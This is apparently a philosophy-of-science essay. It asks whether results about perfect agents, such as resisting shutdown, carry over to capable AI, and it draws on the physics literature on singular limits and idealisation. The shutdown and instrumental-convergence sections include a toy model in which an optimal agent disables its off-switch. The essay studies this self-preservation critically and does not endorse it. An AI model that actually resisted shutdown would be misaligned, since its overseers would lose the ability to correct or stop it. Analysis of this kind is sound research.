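# Singular limits and idealisation in arguments from perfect agents to capable AI

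## Approximation, idealisation and the limit of a perfect agent

Many arguments about advanced artificial intelligence start from a perfect agent, one that always takes the best available action given its goal and what it knows. The person making the argument works out what this agent would do, then concludes that a very capable agent, which still makes mistakes, will do much the same. We can call this a capability-limit argument, since the perfect agent serves as the limit that agents approach as their capability grows without end.

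Shutdown is the standard example. A switched-off agent can do nothing more for its goal, so a perfect agent would, with most goals, stop people from switching it off. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about optimal agents that give some support to this claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) quotes their interpretation that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". If that is right, does it follow that a very good agent will probably resist shutdown too?

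The step from perfect agents to very good ones assumes that agents close to perfect in one respect are also close in others. Whether that is true is a question about limits. Philosophers of physics have studied such questions extensively, because physicists constantly describe finite things, such as a kettle of water, as though they were infinite. Robert Batterman and John Norton supply most of the tools. They disagree about whether anyone can explain boiling and freezing without supposing infinitely many molecules, but school geometry is enough to explain the tools without settling that disagreement.

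### Approximations and idealisations

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, proposed a distinction between two terms that philosophers of science often use interchangeably. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, meaning the system being studied. An idealisation is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

Norton's example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed v changes at the rate g − kv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a friction coefficient, and the exact speed at time t is

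v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall has just begun, every term after the first is tiny, and v = gt is a good approximation. If g is 9.8 metres per second squared and k is 0.1 per second, the body moves at 9.33 metres per second after one second, while the formula gives 9.8, about 5 per cent too much. After thirty seconds the true speed is 93 metres per second and the formula gives 294.

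An idealisation introduces a second system, here an imaginary body of the same mass falling under the same gravity in a vacuum. Its speed is exactly gt, which describes the real body only inexactly. The numbers are the same as in the approximation, but the distinction matters because the second system has other properties that the real one may not share. The body in the vacuum gains speed for ever, while the real body's speed levels off at g/k, here 98 metres per second. In Norton's everyday example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when the question is how the block stacks, but it is misleading about how the block floats. A system is an idealisation only with respect to some properties, and the user has to name them.

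One can always demote an idealisation to an approximation by discarding the second system and keeping the inexact description, but promoting an approximation to an idealisation sometimes fails. For example, a colony of bacteria that keeps doubling roughly follows the law n(t) = n(0)e^(kt). The law is almost never exactly true, since the number of bacteria is a whole number and the right-hand side hardly ever is, but the proportional error shrinks towards zero as the colony grows. However, a colony of infinitely many bacteria cannot serve as the idealisation, because the formula then becomes "infinity = infinity", which describes no growth.

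To make a promotion of this sort, one treats the target as a member of a sequence of systems, lets some parameter grow, and looks for a system that the sequence approaches. A capability-limit argument relies on the same steps, with a real agent as the target, better and better agents as the sequence, and the perfect agent as the system they approach. But people usually skip the sequence and study the perfect agent directly, because it is much easier to study, and then apply the results to the real one.

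### Three shapes

Norton distinguishes limit properties from limit systems, which the phrase "in the limit" tends to conflate. A limit property is the value that some property approaches along a sequence of systems. A limit system is the system, if there is one, that the sequence approaches. Three examples of growing solids show how the two can be related, each using the ratio of surface area to volume as the property.

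A capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length a, with a hemisphere on each end, has surface area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the end caps matter less and the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. The capsule itself becomes an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is also 2. Norton defines the ratio for an infinite cylinder as the limit of the ratio for a finite section as the section gets longer. The limit property is therefore a property of the limit system, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

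A sphere of radius r has area 4πr² and volume 4πr³/3, so its ratio of area to volume is 3/r, which tends to zero as the sphere grows. No limit system has a ratio of zero, however. A sphere is the set of points at a given distance from a centre, and no point of space is infinitely far from any other, so an "infinitely large sphere" would have no points. Zero is still useful as an approximation for large finite spheres, whose ratios approach it without reaching it, but it cannot be part of an idealisation because there is no limit system for it to describe.

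The last example stretches a sphere of radius 1 along one axis into an ellipsoid of half-length a. Its volume is 4πa/3 and, for large a, its area is very nearly π²a, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. As a grows, the ellipsoid, like the capsule, turns into an infinite cylinder of radius 1, but the cylinder's ratio is 2.

| Solid | Ratio at size 1 | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Limit property | Ratio of the limit system |
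|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule (size = cylinder length) | 2.57 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere (size = radius) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | no such system |
| Ellipsoid (size = half-length) | 3 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2 |

As a grows, the ellipsoid x²/a² + y² + z² = 1 approaches a cylinder, but its ratio of surface area to volume does not approach the cylinder's. Near any fixed point on the axis, the first term becomes negligible, leaving y² + z² = 1, the equation of a cylinder. But the ellipsoid's taper stretches with its length. Halfway from the centre to the tip, the cross-section has a radius of about 0.87 however long the ellipsoid is, so the slender parts never become a negligible share of the whole. An infinite cylinder has no slender parts. Using it in place of a long ellipsoid would therefore underestimate the ratio by 15 per cent, and choosing a longer ellipsoid would not remove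 the error.

The same solid shows that when two quantities go to infinity, the result can depend on the order of limits, meaning which quantity goes first. Two planes, each at distance L from the centre, cut the ellipsoid, and we look only at the piece between them. If a goes to infinity first, the piece becomes a length of cylinder, and the answer approaches 2 as L then grows. If L goes to infinity first, the planes pass beyond the tips, so the piece is the whole ellipsoid, and the answer approaches 2.36 as a then grows.

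A perfect agent could fit any of these cases. If it is related to capable agents as the cylinder is to long capsules, the inference about shutdown is sound. If it is related to them as the cylinder is to long ellipsoids, the perfect agent is well defined and easy to work with, but using it leads to the wrong conclusion about the property at issue. If there is no perfect agent, just as there is no infinite sphere, we can still ask what capable agents tend towards as they improve. Norton also points out that even a successful promotion is dispensable, because to know that the limit system agrees with the limit property, we must already have the limit property, which is all we needed. This is awkward for agents, because the perfect agent seemed to spare us the hard work of following the sequence of imperfect agents.

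### Regular and singular limits

Batterman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, draws a related contrast between limiting behaviour, as some quantity ε approaches zero, and behaviour in the limit, when ε is exactly zero. In a regular limit, the limiting behaviour smoothly approaches the behaviour at zero, whereas in a singular limit the behaviour at zero differs in kind from the behaviour at any nonzero ε, however small.

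Two quadratic equations show the difference. In x² + x − 9ε = 0, the small quantity is in the constant term. The roots are 0.083 and −1.083 at ε = 0.01, and 0.009 and −1.009 at ε = 0.001, approaching the roots at ε = 0, which are 0 and −1. In εx² + x − 9 = 0, ε multiplies the squared term instead. The roots are 8.31 and −108.31 at ε = 0.01, 8.92 and −1,008.92 at ε = 0.001, and 8.99 and −10,008.99 at ε = 0.0001. One root approaches 9 while the other tends to minus infinity. At ε = 0 the squared term disappears, leaving x − 9 = 0, which has one root, although the equation has two for every positive ε.

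The ε = 0 equation is an excellent guide to the root near 9, but it gives the wrong number of roots and the wrong smallest root, and reducing ε brings neither answer closer to the truth. So a limit can be regular for one question and singular for another. We therefore can't certify the perfect agent as a good model of capable agents in general. We have to check the model separately for each question, such as shutdown or the hoarding of resources.

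*Singular Limits*, by the physicist Michael Berry (2002), gives a less mathematical illustration. Finding half a maggot in a bitten apple is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, because the eater has swallowed more of it. By that progression, finding no maggot should be worst of all, yet an apple with no maggot is fine. Berry thinks limits in physics are usually singular, which is a reason for caution about assuming that limits in other fields are smooth by default.

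Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, complains that writers use the word "singular" loosely. He asks them to say separately whether a sequence of systems has a limit system, whether the values of some quantity have a limit, and, if both exist, whether that limit equals the quantity's value in the limit system. He finds nothing mysterious in cases like the capsule or the growing sphere, where the limit is used because it is convenient and accurate enough. A puzzle arises only when both limits exist, the two values differ, and observations match the limit system. Long ellipsoids pose no such puzzle, since measurements would agree with 2.36 and one would drop the cylinder.

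Butterfield warns that a model often becomes unrealistic well before it reaches its limit, a point that the literature on limits had mostly overlooked. If an imaginary roulette wheel spins faster and faster, Newton's mechanics stops applying to it long before its speed is infinite. A chain of magnetic particles that keeps getting longer eventually spans cosmic distances, where the curvature of spacetime matters. This does not undermine Butterfield's own examples, because the behaviour of interest already appears, in a weaker form, at far smaller values. A capability-limit argument should likewise show that the behaviour it describes appears before the model becomes unrealistic. If resistance to shutdown appeared only at levels of capability that no physical machine could reach, we could not infer from its presence in a perfect agent that real machines would resist shutdown.

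### The minimum about agents

The vocabulary for agents comes from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The action leads to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation.

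Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives fifty steps from now counts as about 0.005 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.6 with γ = 0.99, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. A steady reward of 1 at every step, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99.

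An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected discounted reward. Real agents fall short of this. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) call an agent ε-optimal if its choices forgo at most ε of the best expected discounted reward available. This definition limits how much reward the agent gives up but leaves open which action it takes.

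A toy case shows how these ideas apply to shutdown. An agent will earn 1 unit of reward at every step from the next one on, unless its operators switch it off, which they are about to do. It can disable the switch now for a one-off penalty of 5. With a discount factor of γ, disabling the switch is worth γ/(1 − γ) − 5 and doing nothing is worth 0. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch is worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the optimal policy does it. At γ = 0.8, it is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so the optimal policy lets the operators go ahead. The crossover is at γ = 5/6. Both agents are perfect but only one resists, so "a perfect agent would resist shutdown" is already shorthand for a claim about agents with certain rewards, discount factors and penalties for disabling the switch.

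### Instrumental convergence

The claim that resistance is nevertheless typical is called the instrumental convergence thesis. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it, attaining any of several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) discusses five of them. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, since if it still exists later it can work for its goal then. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a future self with a different goal would work for something else. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with nearly any goal.

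Much of that statement depends on the inference marked by "therefore", and Thorstad splits the thesis there. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad observes that money would help almost anyone with almost anything, but it does not follow that people who could get away with robbing a bank would rob one, because they also care about other people and about the law. This objection concerns what agents value. It would apply even to a flawless reasoner with scruples, so it is separate from the question of limits, though the two often appear together.

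Bostrom holds that predicting an agent from its instrumental reasons becomes more useful the more intelligent the agent is, since a more intelligent agent is likelier to recognise the reasons it has. This is the original form of the capability-limit argument. Agents at every level of intelligence have these reasons, but mistakes obscure the effect on their behaviour, and this happens less as intelligence rises. The argument does not yet show that behaviour approaches that of a perfect agent smoothly, and Bostrom's own qualifications suggest that the approach may be uneven. A superintelligence without rivals would, for very many goals, have reason to gather resources across the reachable universe. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find it not worth the effort, and one that arrives late among equals may find everything taken. These cases differ in what the agent's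 situation makes worthwhile, as well as in how well the agent reasons.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), a later formal treatment, reaches a similarly mixed result. It concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may not predict much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. In Tarsney's analysis, the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent could reason almost perfectly without having that chance.

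### What "more capable" can mean

We therefore cannot safely treat capability as one quantity with one limit. Tětek and colleagues distinguish agents that choose badly, agents with inaccurate beliefs, agents that discount the future too steeply and agents with an inaccurate version of the utility function their designers intended. The last is a fault in the goal, and we can set it aside here because instrumental convergence is meant to hold across goals. An agent can become more capable by choosing better, holding more accurate beliefs, discounting the future less steeply or gaining computing power.

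Reducing optimisation error shrinks ε and leaves everything else fixed. In the toy case with γ = 0.8, disabling the switch forgoes 1 unit, so any agent with ε below 1 lets itself be switched off. With γ = 0.9, leaving the switch alone forgoes 4 units, so any agent with ε below 4 disables it. Better optimisation moves the agent towards the optimal policy, which here depends on the agent's patience, γ.

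Better knowledge works differently, because it can make an agent either more or less inclined to resist being switched off. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 optimises flawlessly but is unsure whether the operators mean to press the switch, and gives it probability p. Disabling the switch is now worth 9p − 5, which is positive only if p is above 5/9. An agent that puts the chance at one in ten therefore leaves the switch alone, with no error of reasoning. If the operators do mean to press it, the agent will resist once it learns this. An agent that wrongly expected to be switched off would instead lose its motive to resist when it learned the truth.

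A longer horizon means that γ moves towards 1. In the toy case, γ/(1 − γ) then grows without bound and eventually exceeds any fixed penalty for staying switched on. This limit is the most favourable to the claim about shutdown, but the limit system itself is problematic. At γ = 1 exactly, an agent that incurs a penalty of 5 and then earns 1 at every step for ever has an infinite total, and so does an agent that incurs a penalty of 500, so the two can no longer be distinguished by their totals. Norton's bacteria example fails in the same way. Patience may also not be a capability at all. An agent may discount the future because planning far ahead is too hard for it, which is a limitation that progress could remove, or because it cares less about what comes later, which is part of its goal. Tětek and colleagues model the first situation, in which there is a correct discount factor and the agent's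 is too low.

Engineers can buy more computation more directly than they can buy other improvements, and it is only loosely related to those improvements. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. They note that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A program that eventually finds the right action is a poor substitute, as with their example of a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. They instead propose the standard of bounded optimality, which an agent meets by running the best program that its particular machine can run in its particular environment. On a slow machine, the best program might not reason about the switch at all,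 because the time is better spent on something else.

Each time that machine is given more computing power, its best program changes. The sequence of machines is well defined at every stage, but it does not end in a perfectly rational machine. This alone does not rule out the perfect agent as an idealisation, because Norton allows idealising systems to be fictions or mathematical objects, and an optimal policy can exist as a mathematical object even when nothing could compute it in time. The test is whether the perfect agent's properties agree with those that the improving machines approach.

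Real systems improve in several of these respects at once, so the order of limits matters for agents as it did for the ellipsoid. Tětek and colleagues prove a bound on how much an otherwise perfect agent can lose through inaccurate beliefs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are never off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), where γ is the discount factor. With an error of one percentage point, the agent can lose at most 1.65 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 99.5 out of a possible 100, and the worst-case loss is at least half of that. If the error goes to zero first, the loss vanishes for every degree of patience, but if patience increases first while the error stays fixed, the guarantee becomes worthless. A typical agent may do far better than these worst cases, but the result does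 not guarantee that an agent gets closer to the perfect agent if its horizon lengthens faster than its beliefs improve.

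## Whether a limit that misbehaves can explain finite systems

Batterman argues that a limit is sometimes indispensable for explaining finite systems, even when the system at the limit differs in kind from every system leading up to it. The main cases are phase transitions, the sudden changes that occur when water boils or a heated magnet loses its magnetism, which physicists usually explain by supposing infinitely many particles. Norton accepts the physics but denies that the explanation involves an infinite system. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues report in *Infinite Idealizations in Science* that the two camps have been called "essentialists", who think that science cannot do without some idealisations, and "dispensabilists", who think that mature science can.

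### Magnets and drops

Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, models a magnet as a lattice of N spins, tiny magnets that can each point up or down. Above a critical temperature, the spins point both ways in equal numbers and cancel out. Below it, more point one way than the other, and the block becomes magnetic. In thermodynamics, which describes heat without reference to particles, the magnetisation is exactly zero above the critical temperature and starts to rise abruptly below it, so its curve is not smooth at that temperature.

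In statistical mechanics, physicists try to derive the same behaviour from the particles. They start from the partition function, a sum with one term for each of the 2^N arrangements of N spins. Each term is a positive exponential, and a finite sum of these is always analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. The magnetisation of a finite magnet therefore changes smoothly at every temperature, however large the magnet is, and an abrupt change can appear only with infinitely many spins. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that phase transitions require infinite systems, but every real magnet is finite.

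The philosopher Craig Callender suggests that the magnetisation of a real magnet may only rise very steeply, and that thermodynamics simplifies this rise into a break. On this view, we take thermodynamics too seriously if we expect to find a real break in the statistical mechanics.

Batterman thinks a smooth curve loses something real, even when it is steep enough to look discontinuous. In his view, boiling water and dripping taps exhibit physical discontinuities, and only a mathematical discontinuity represents them faithfully.

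He also argues from the way approximations fail near the critical temperature. In mean field theory, physicists assume that each spin in the magnet responds only to the average of all the others. This works well at most temperatures. Just below the critical temperature, however, the magnetisation is proportional to t^β, where t is the distance from that temperature as a fraction of it. Mean field theory gives β as 1/2, but the measured value is about 0.325. When t shrinks by a factor of 100, the theory therefore predicts that the magnetisation will fall by a factor of 10, but it actually falls by a factor of about 4.5. The theory fails because it leaves out fluctuations. Near the critical temperature, spins that are far apart start to vary together, and the average no longer represents the influences on any one spin. Callender had cited mean field theory as a reason to expect that physicists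 could do without the infinite limit, but Batterman points out that the theory uses that limit too.

Substances with very different molecules share the same few exponents, which is called universality. Batterman distinguishes explaining why one particular magnet behaved as it did from explaining why many kinds of things behave in the same way. Even a complete account of every spin in one magnet would explain only that magnet's behaviour, because the account for the next magnet would be quite different. To explain the shared behaviour, we have to show why most of the details don't matter.

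Physicists obtain that answer by renormalisation. They group neighbouring spins into blocks, treat each block as a single spin, and adjust the description of the forces so that the total energy and other bulk properties stay the same. Then they repeat these steps. Exactly at the critical point, there is no characteristic length over which spins vary together, so the description looks the same at every scale. With each repetition, the descriptions of very different materials get closer to a single shared description, and those materials have the same exponents. For Batterman, the singular limit is therefore part of the reason why the materials' details don't affect the exponents, and an explanation that avoided the limit would fail to account for this.

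His other example is a drop breaking away from a tap. Just before the break, the neck of water becomes much thinner than the nozzle or any other relevant length, so its shape depends on almost nothing except its own thickness. As the neck thins, it keeps the same shape on a smaller and smaller scale. Jens Eggers and Todd Dupont found a solution of this kind that agrees well with the equations of fluid flow when viscosity is low. Those equations treat water as continuous, so they cannot be right at the scale of atoms, and they produce infinite quantities at the moment of the break. But Eggers showed that one can continue the solution past the break without putting in any microscopic length, which suggests that molecular details make little difference to the shape. In *Idealization and modeling* (2008), Batterman compares this approach with simulations of individual molecules and still concludes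 that the explanation needs the continuum.

Batterman also mentions a case in which universality fails. If the liquid in the drop is much less viscous than the fluid around it, the shape at the break depends on how the drop started. So a singularity in the equations does not guarantee that details are irrelevant, and researchers have to check for each kind of drop whether they are.

### Norton's reply

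Norton begins with the claim that only an infinite system can give us a function with a break in it. He imagines a particle of type n, where n is a whole number, that produces the potential (x/L)^(2n) at a distance x from the centre. The potential is smooth for every n, but as n grows it approaches a square well, which is zero at distances less than L and infinite beyond L.

| n | x = 0.9L | x = 0.999L | x = L | x = 1.1L |
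|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.82 | 1 | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁹¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | about 10⁸²⁸ |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

We obtained the square well by taking the limit of a series of smooth functions, without needing a particle of type infinity. If n is around 10²³, roughly the number of molecules in a teaspoon of water, no measurement could distinguish the smooth potential from the square one. Norton thinks the same is true of phase transitions. The broken curve is the limit of the smooth curves of finite systems, and it describes a large finite system extremely well.

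The table also shows that at x = 0.9L the potential is negligible by n = 100, but at x = 0.999L it has hardly begun to fall. However large n is, the potential is more than a half at points close enough to the wall, although the square well's potential is zero there. The approximation becomes excellent at any fixed distance from the wall as n grows, but no single value of n makes it good at every distance.

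Norton also argues that renormalisation requires finite systems. Suppose a cube contains 512 spins. Grouping them in blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 leaves 64 spins, and doing so again leaves 8. At each step the physicist requires the old and new descriptions to have the same partition function, and derives all the other changes from this. For a uniform system the partition function is in effect a product with one factor for each component, so with infinitely many components it is either zero or infinite. Equating two zeros or two infinities doesn't determine how the description should change. The method therefore works on finite systems throughout. In diagrams of the process, critical points appear as points that the finite systems approach, and the exponents come from the behaviour of finite systems near those points.

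If that is right, renormalisation uses what Norton calls limit properties and needs no limit system. He makes a similar point in *Infinite Idealizations* (2012) about thermodynamically reversible processes, which people often describe as taking infinitely long. He thinks the idea of a reversible process describes processes that take a very long but finite time.

Norton also thinks that the infinite system can be positively misleading. His example is a row of equal masses, each joined to its neighbours by springs. If the row is finite and at rest, it stays at rest until something disturbs it. An infinite row need not. Take all the masses and springs to be of unit size, and let x_n be the distance of mass n from its resting place. Newton's laws then give

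d²x_n/dt² = (x_(n+1) − x_n) − (x_n − x_(n−1))

Norton lets masses 1 and 2 both move according to x(t) = (1/t)e^(−1/t) after time zero. Their speed, acceleration and all further rates of change are zero at time zero, and x grows very slowly at first, from about 4 × 10⁻⁴² at t = 0.01 to 0.0005 at t = 0.1 and 0.37 at t = 1. Nothing outside the row pushes these masses, so their neighbours must. Rearranging the equation for mass 2 shows that mass 3 must move according to x₃ = d²x₂/dt² + 2x₂ − x₁ to drive it. Mass 4 then has to drive mass 3, and so on along the row in both directions. In a finite row this would stop at the last mass, which has no further neighbour to drive it, but in an infinite row there is always another neighbour. The whole row can therefore either stay still or start moving by itself, and both outcomes obey Newton's laws at every mass.

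Every finite row is deterministic and conserves energy, and the infinite row does neither, so the infinite row is not a good idealisation of long finite ones in these respects. Physicists who study infinite systems add conditions to rule out such solutions, for example a limit on how far any component can move. Norton emphasises that they choose these conditions to make the infinite system match what they already know about finite ones, and he describes this by saying that finite systems "control" infinite ones.

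Batterman claims that the discontinuities are real. Norton replies that a true discontinuity in a magnet would refute the atomic theory of matter, since a magnet made of finitely many atoms cannot have one. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who notes that the sharp change becomes rounded in experiments on deliberately small samples. This seems to be strong evidence for Norton on the factual question. The breaking drop does not obviously help Batterman, because at the scale where the neck parts there are only molecules moving away from one another. But the evidence leaves open whether we need the infinite limit to understand why so many systems behave alike.

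### Behaviour that appears before the limit

Butterfield tries to accommodate both sides. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with the behaviour of some other class of systems, such as the system's parts. He argues that, in his examples, we can deduce a strong form of emergent behaviour from the more basic theory by taking a limit, but that a weaker form already appears in finite systems and only the weaker form is physically real.

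One of his examples is the roulette wheel. Suppose a wheel has N red arcs alternating with N black ones, all of equal size, and is badly biased. If position around the rim runs from 0 to 1, let the probability density of stopping at x be 2x, so that the wheel hardly ever stops near the start. The probability of black is then 1/2 + 1/(4N), which is 0.75 with one arc of each colour, 0.514 with 18 of each, and 0.5025 with 100 of each. The odds become exactly even only in the limit, but they are nearly even long before that, and the same is true for many other biases. The error is known for every N, so explaining the nearly even odds doesn't require a wheel with infinitely many arcs.

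Butterfield also rejects the idea that emergence is a matter of singular limits. The limit is singular in only two of his four examples, fractals and phase transitions. And a singular limit can occur without emergence, as Andrew Wayne argued in a reply to fellow philosopher Alexander Rueger. Both discuss the van der Pol oscillator, which obeys the equation x″ − ε(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0. Small swings gain energy and large swings lose it, at a rate that depends on ε. When ε is zero, neither happens, and swings that start at size 1 stay that size forever. For any small positive ε, they eventually settle at a size of about 2.

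How long this takes depends on ε. To a good approximation, the size of the swings after time t is 2/√(1 + 3e^(−εt)). With ε = 0.01, the size is only 1.04 at time 10 but 2.00 by time 1,000. With ε = 0.001, it is 1.004 at time 10 and 1.38 at time 1,000, and it reaches 2.00 only by about time 10,000. The oscillator with ε = 0 therefore predicts the swings very well at early times but badly at late ones, and a smaller ε only delays the failure. This is not mysterious, because the final size of the swings follows from the equation with ε greater than zero.

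### Rainbows and infinite populations

Some of the debate concerns light, which travels in rays in the older theory and consists of waves in the more fundamental one. Rainbows have the same pattern of bright and dark fringes whatever the exact shape of the raindrops. Batterman holds that one cannot explain this without mentioning caustics, the curves along which rays bunch together. Belot (2005), in *Whose Devil? Which Details?*, objects that one can define the mathematics of rays within the mathematics of waves, so only the waves need a physical interpretation and the explanation uses nothing from outside the fundamental theory.

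In *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"* (2004), Batterman accepts the mathematics. But he says that to explain how a change in the shape of a raindrop affects the fringes, we have to talk about lines of concentrated light leaving the drop, which are rays. He denies that this commits him to the existence of rays, and claims only that some explanations have to refer to an idealisation that is strictly false. He also gives the example of a shock wave in a tube of gas. Physicists treat the gas as continuous, which shrinks the thin region of colliding molecules to a surface with no thickness. Their equations fail on that surface, but it still determines how the gas on one side is related to the gas on the other.

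In a review of *The Devil in the Details*, where Batterman first set out these views, Hooker is not convinced that an explanation requires something just because it uses the word for it. We cannot explain away a report of a flying saucer without using the term "flying saucer". Hooker also notes that we can sometimes show details to be irrelevant without taking any limit. If a system conserves energy, for instance, it can only reach states with the same total energy, whatever else is true of it.

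Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, looks for a position between Norton's and Batterman's, using a simpler example from biology. The proportion of animals with an inherited trait changes partly through natural selection and partly through chance, which biologists call drift. Suppose selection leads us to expect that 60 per cent of the next generation will have the trait. If chance acts on each animal independently, the actual figure will typically differ from this by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, 5 in a population of 100, and 1.5 in a population of 1,000. Biologists often leave drift out and justify this by saying that the population is infinite.

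Taken literally, an infinite population has no definite proportion of animals with a trait if infinitely many have it and infinitely many lack it. Lining them up alternately gives a half, while putting two with the trait before each one without it gives two thirds. So biologists cannot simply set the population size to infinity as they might set air resistance to zero. Strevens calls setting air resistance to zero a simple idealisation and thinks the infinite population is an asymptotic one.

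In Strevens's account, the biologist starts with models of populations of 10, 25, 50 and so on, and rewrites each in terms of proportions instead of numbers of animals. As the populations grow, the rewritten models approach the idealisation, a model in which chance plays no part in how the proportion changes. Norton is right that this model contains no infinite population, since it does not represent population size, and we call the population infinite only by convention. But Strevens sides with Batterman in thinking that it is a genuine model that can explain things, not just an aid to calculation. By using it, the biologist tells other scientists that drift does not matter to what is being explained.

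The models approach a limit only relative to some standard of closeness, and Strevens thinks the standard should depend on what we want to explain. He illustrates this in a section on rainbows that he left out of the published paper. If the wavelength of light shrinks to a tenth, the fringes become ten times as dense and the brightest part becomes about twice as bright. The fringes never fade, so the brightness at a given point does not approach what the ray theory predicts, but the brightness curve averaged over small intervals does. The ray theory is therefore a good guide if we are asking about the average, but not if we are asking about a point.

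The parties agree that real magnets contain finitely many spins, that the theorem about finite sums is correct, that renormalisation succeeds, and that taking limits is an acceptable mathematical technique. They disagree mainly about whether a good explanation must refer to the limit system or whether it is enough to know what finite systems approach. In a doctoral thesis, Palacios sides with those who think phase transitions can be reduced to statistical mechanics, even in cases with two infinite limits. But Batterman's argument does not justify studying only the limit system and assuming that finite systems resemble it. He wants to explain exponents that experimenters have measured in finite samples.

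### Controlling an idealisation

Batterman offers a more practical distinction, which he takes from the philosopher Lawrence Sklar. An idealisation is controllable if we can work out from our theory how to compensate for it. A frictionless plane is controllable, because we can add some friction and calculate the difference it makes. The infinite magnet is also controllable at temperatures well away from the critical one, where physicists can calculate how much a finite magnet should fluctuate. Batterman thinks we lose this control at the critical temperature.

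Wayne's *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* argues that idealisations are harder to control than they seem. Galileo's pendulum, which swings for ever in the absence of air, is a standard example of a harmless idealisation. If air resistance were proportional to speed, as Galileo supposed, we could correct for it exactly. But part of the resistance on a real pendulum grows with the square of the speed. The usual method of adding small corrections then works only for a short time, because some of the corrections grow without limit. Physicists have other methods that give accurate answers, but they must first assume that the size of the swings changes slowly, and Wayne thinks this assumption comes from observing pendulums rather than from the theory. He concludes that idealisations can explain even when we cannot fully correct them. For predicting a pendulum, though, how long the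 answer stays accurate may matter more than where the assumption comes from.

De-idealisation means checking an idealisation by putting back some of what it leaves out. Critics object that this asks too much, since nobody has a complete description to compare the model with. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that we only need a description that is more realistic in the relevant respects. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract each other, and the van der Waals equation corrects for both. For a mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than 0.1 per cent. In a 0.05-litre container, they differ by a factor of more than three. The comparison shows where the ideal gas law is safe to use, even though the van der Waals equation is itself an idealisation.

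Luo and Chua think that this sort of comparison, which varies a parameter within a single family of models, is the most rigorous kind but is not always possible. For example, the cosmological constant gives empty space a slight curvature, but physicists cannot justify treating spacetime as flat by letting the constant shrink to zero, because the energy does not change continuously in that limit. In other cases one can compare an idealised model with models of a different type. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them resulted from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. One can also compare a model with a better understood model of another phenomenon, as physicists have done with gravitational and electromagnetic waves. Or one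 can check whether a model's predictions get closer to a range of measurements as people refine it.

Luo and Chua believe that Norton, Butterfield and others have largely dealt with Batterman's worry that some infinite idealisations are indispensable. For phase transitions, they say, a large finite number of molecules is enough.

### Four checks for a limit argument

Whichever side is right about explanation, we can draw a conclusion about finite systems from a limit only if finite systems near the limit behave in the relevant way. Four questions help establish whether they do. The limit may still be useful after a negative answer, because the conclusion may hold within a narrower range.

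A population of n animals can serve as the test case. Half carry one variant of a gene and half carry another, and selection favours neither. Each animal in the next generation inherits its variant from a randomly chosen animal in the present one. In the infinite-population model, the two variants remain equally common for ever.

1. Is there an error bound for finite cases? It is not enough to prove that the error shrinks to zero as n grows, because this does not tell us how large n has to be. Here we can do better. After one generation the share of each variant typically differs from a half by 50/√n percentage points, which is half a point in a population of 10,000.

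2. Does the bound hold uniformly as other quantities vary? In this case it does not hold for all lengths of time. In the same population of 10,000, the typical difference is about 5 points after 100 generations and about 40 points after 10,000. The infinite model is reliable only when the number of generations is small compared with the number of animals.

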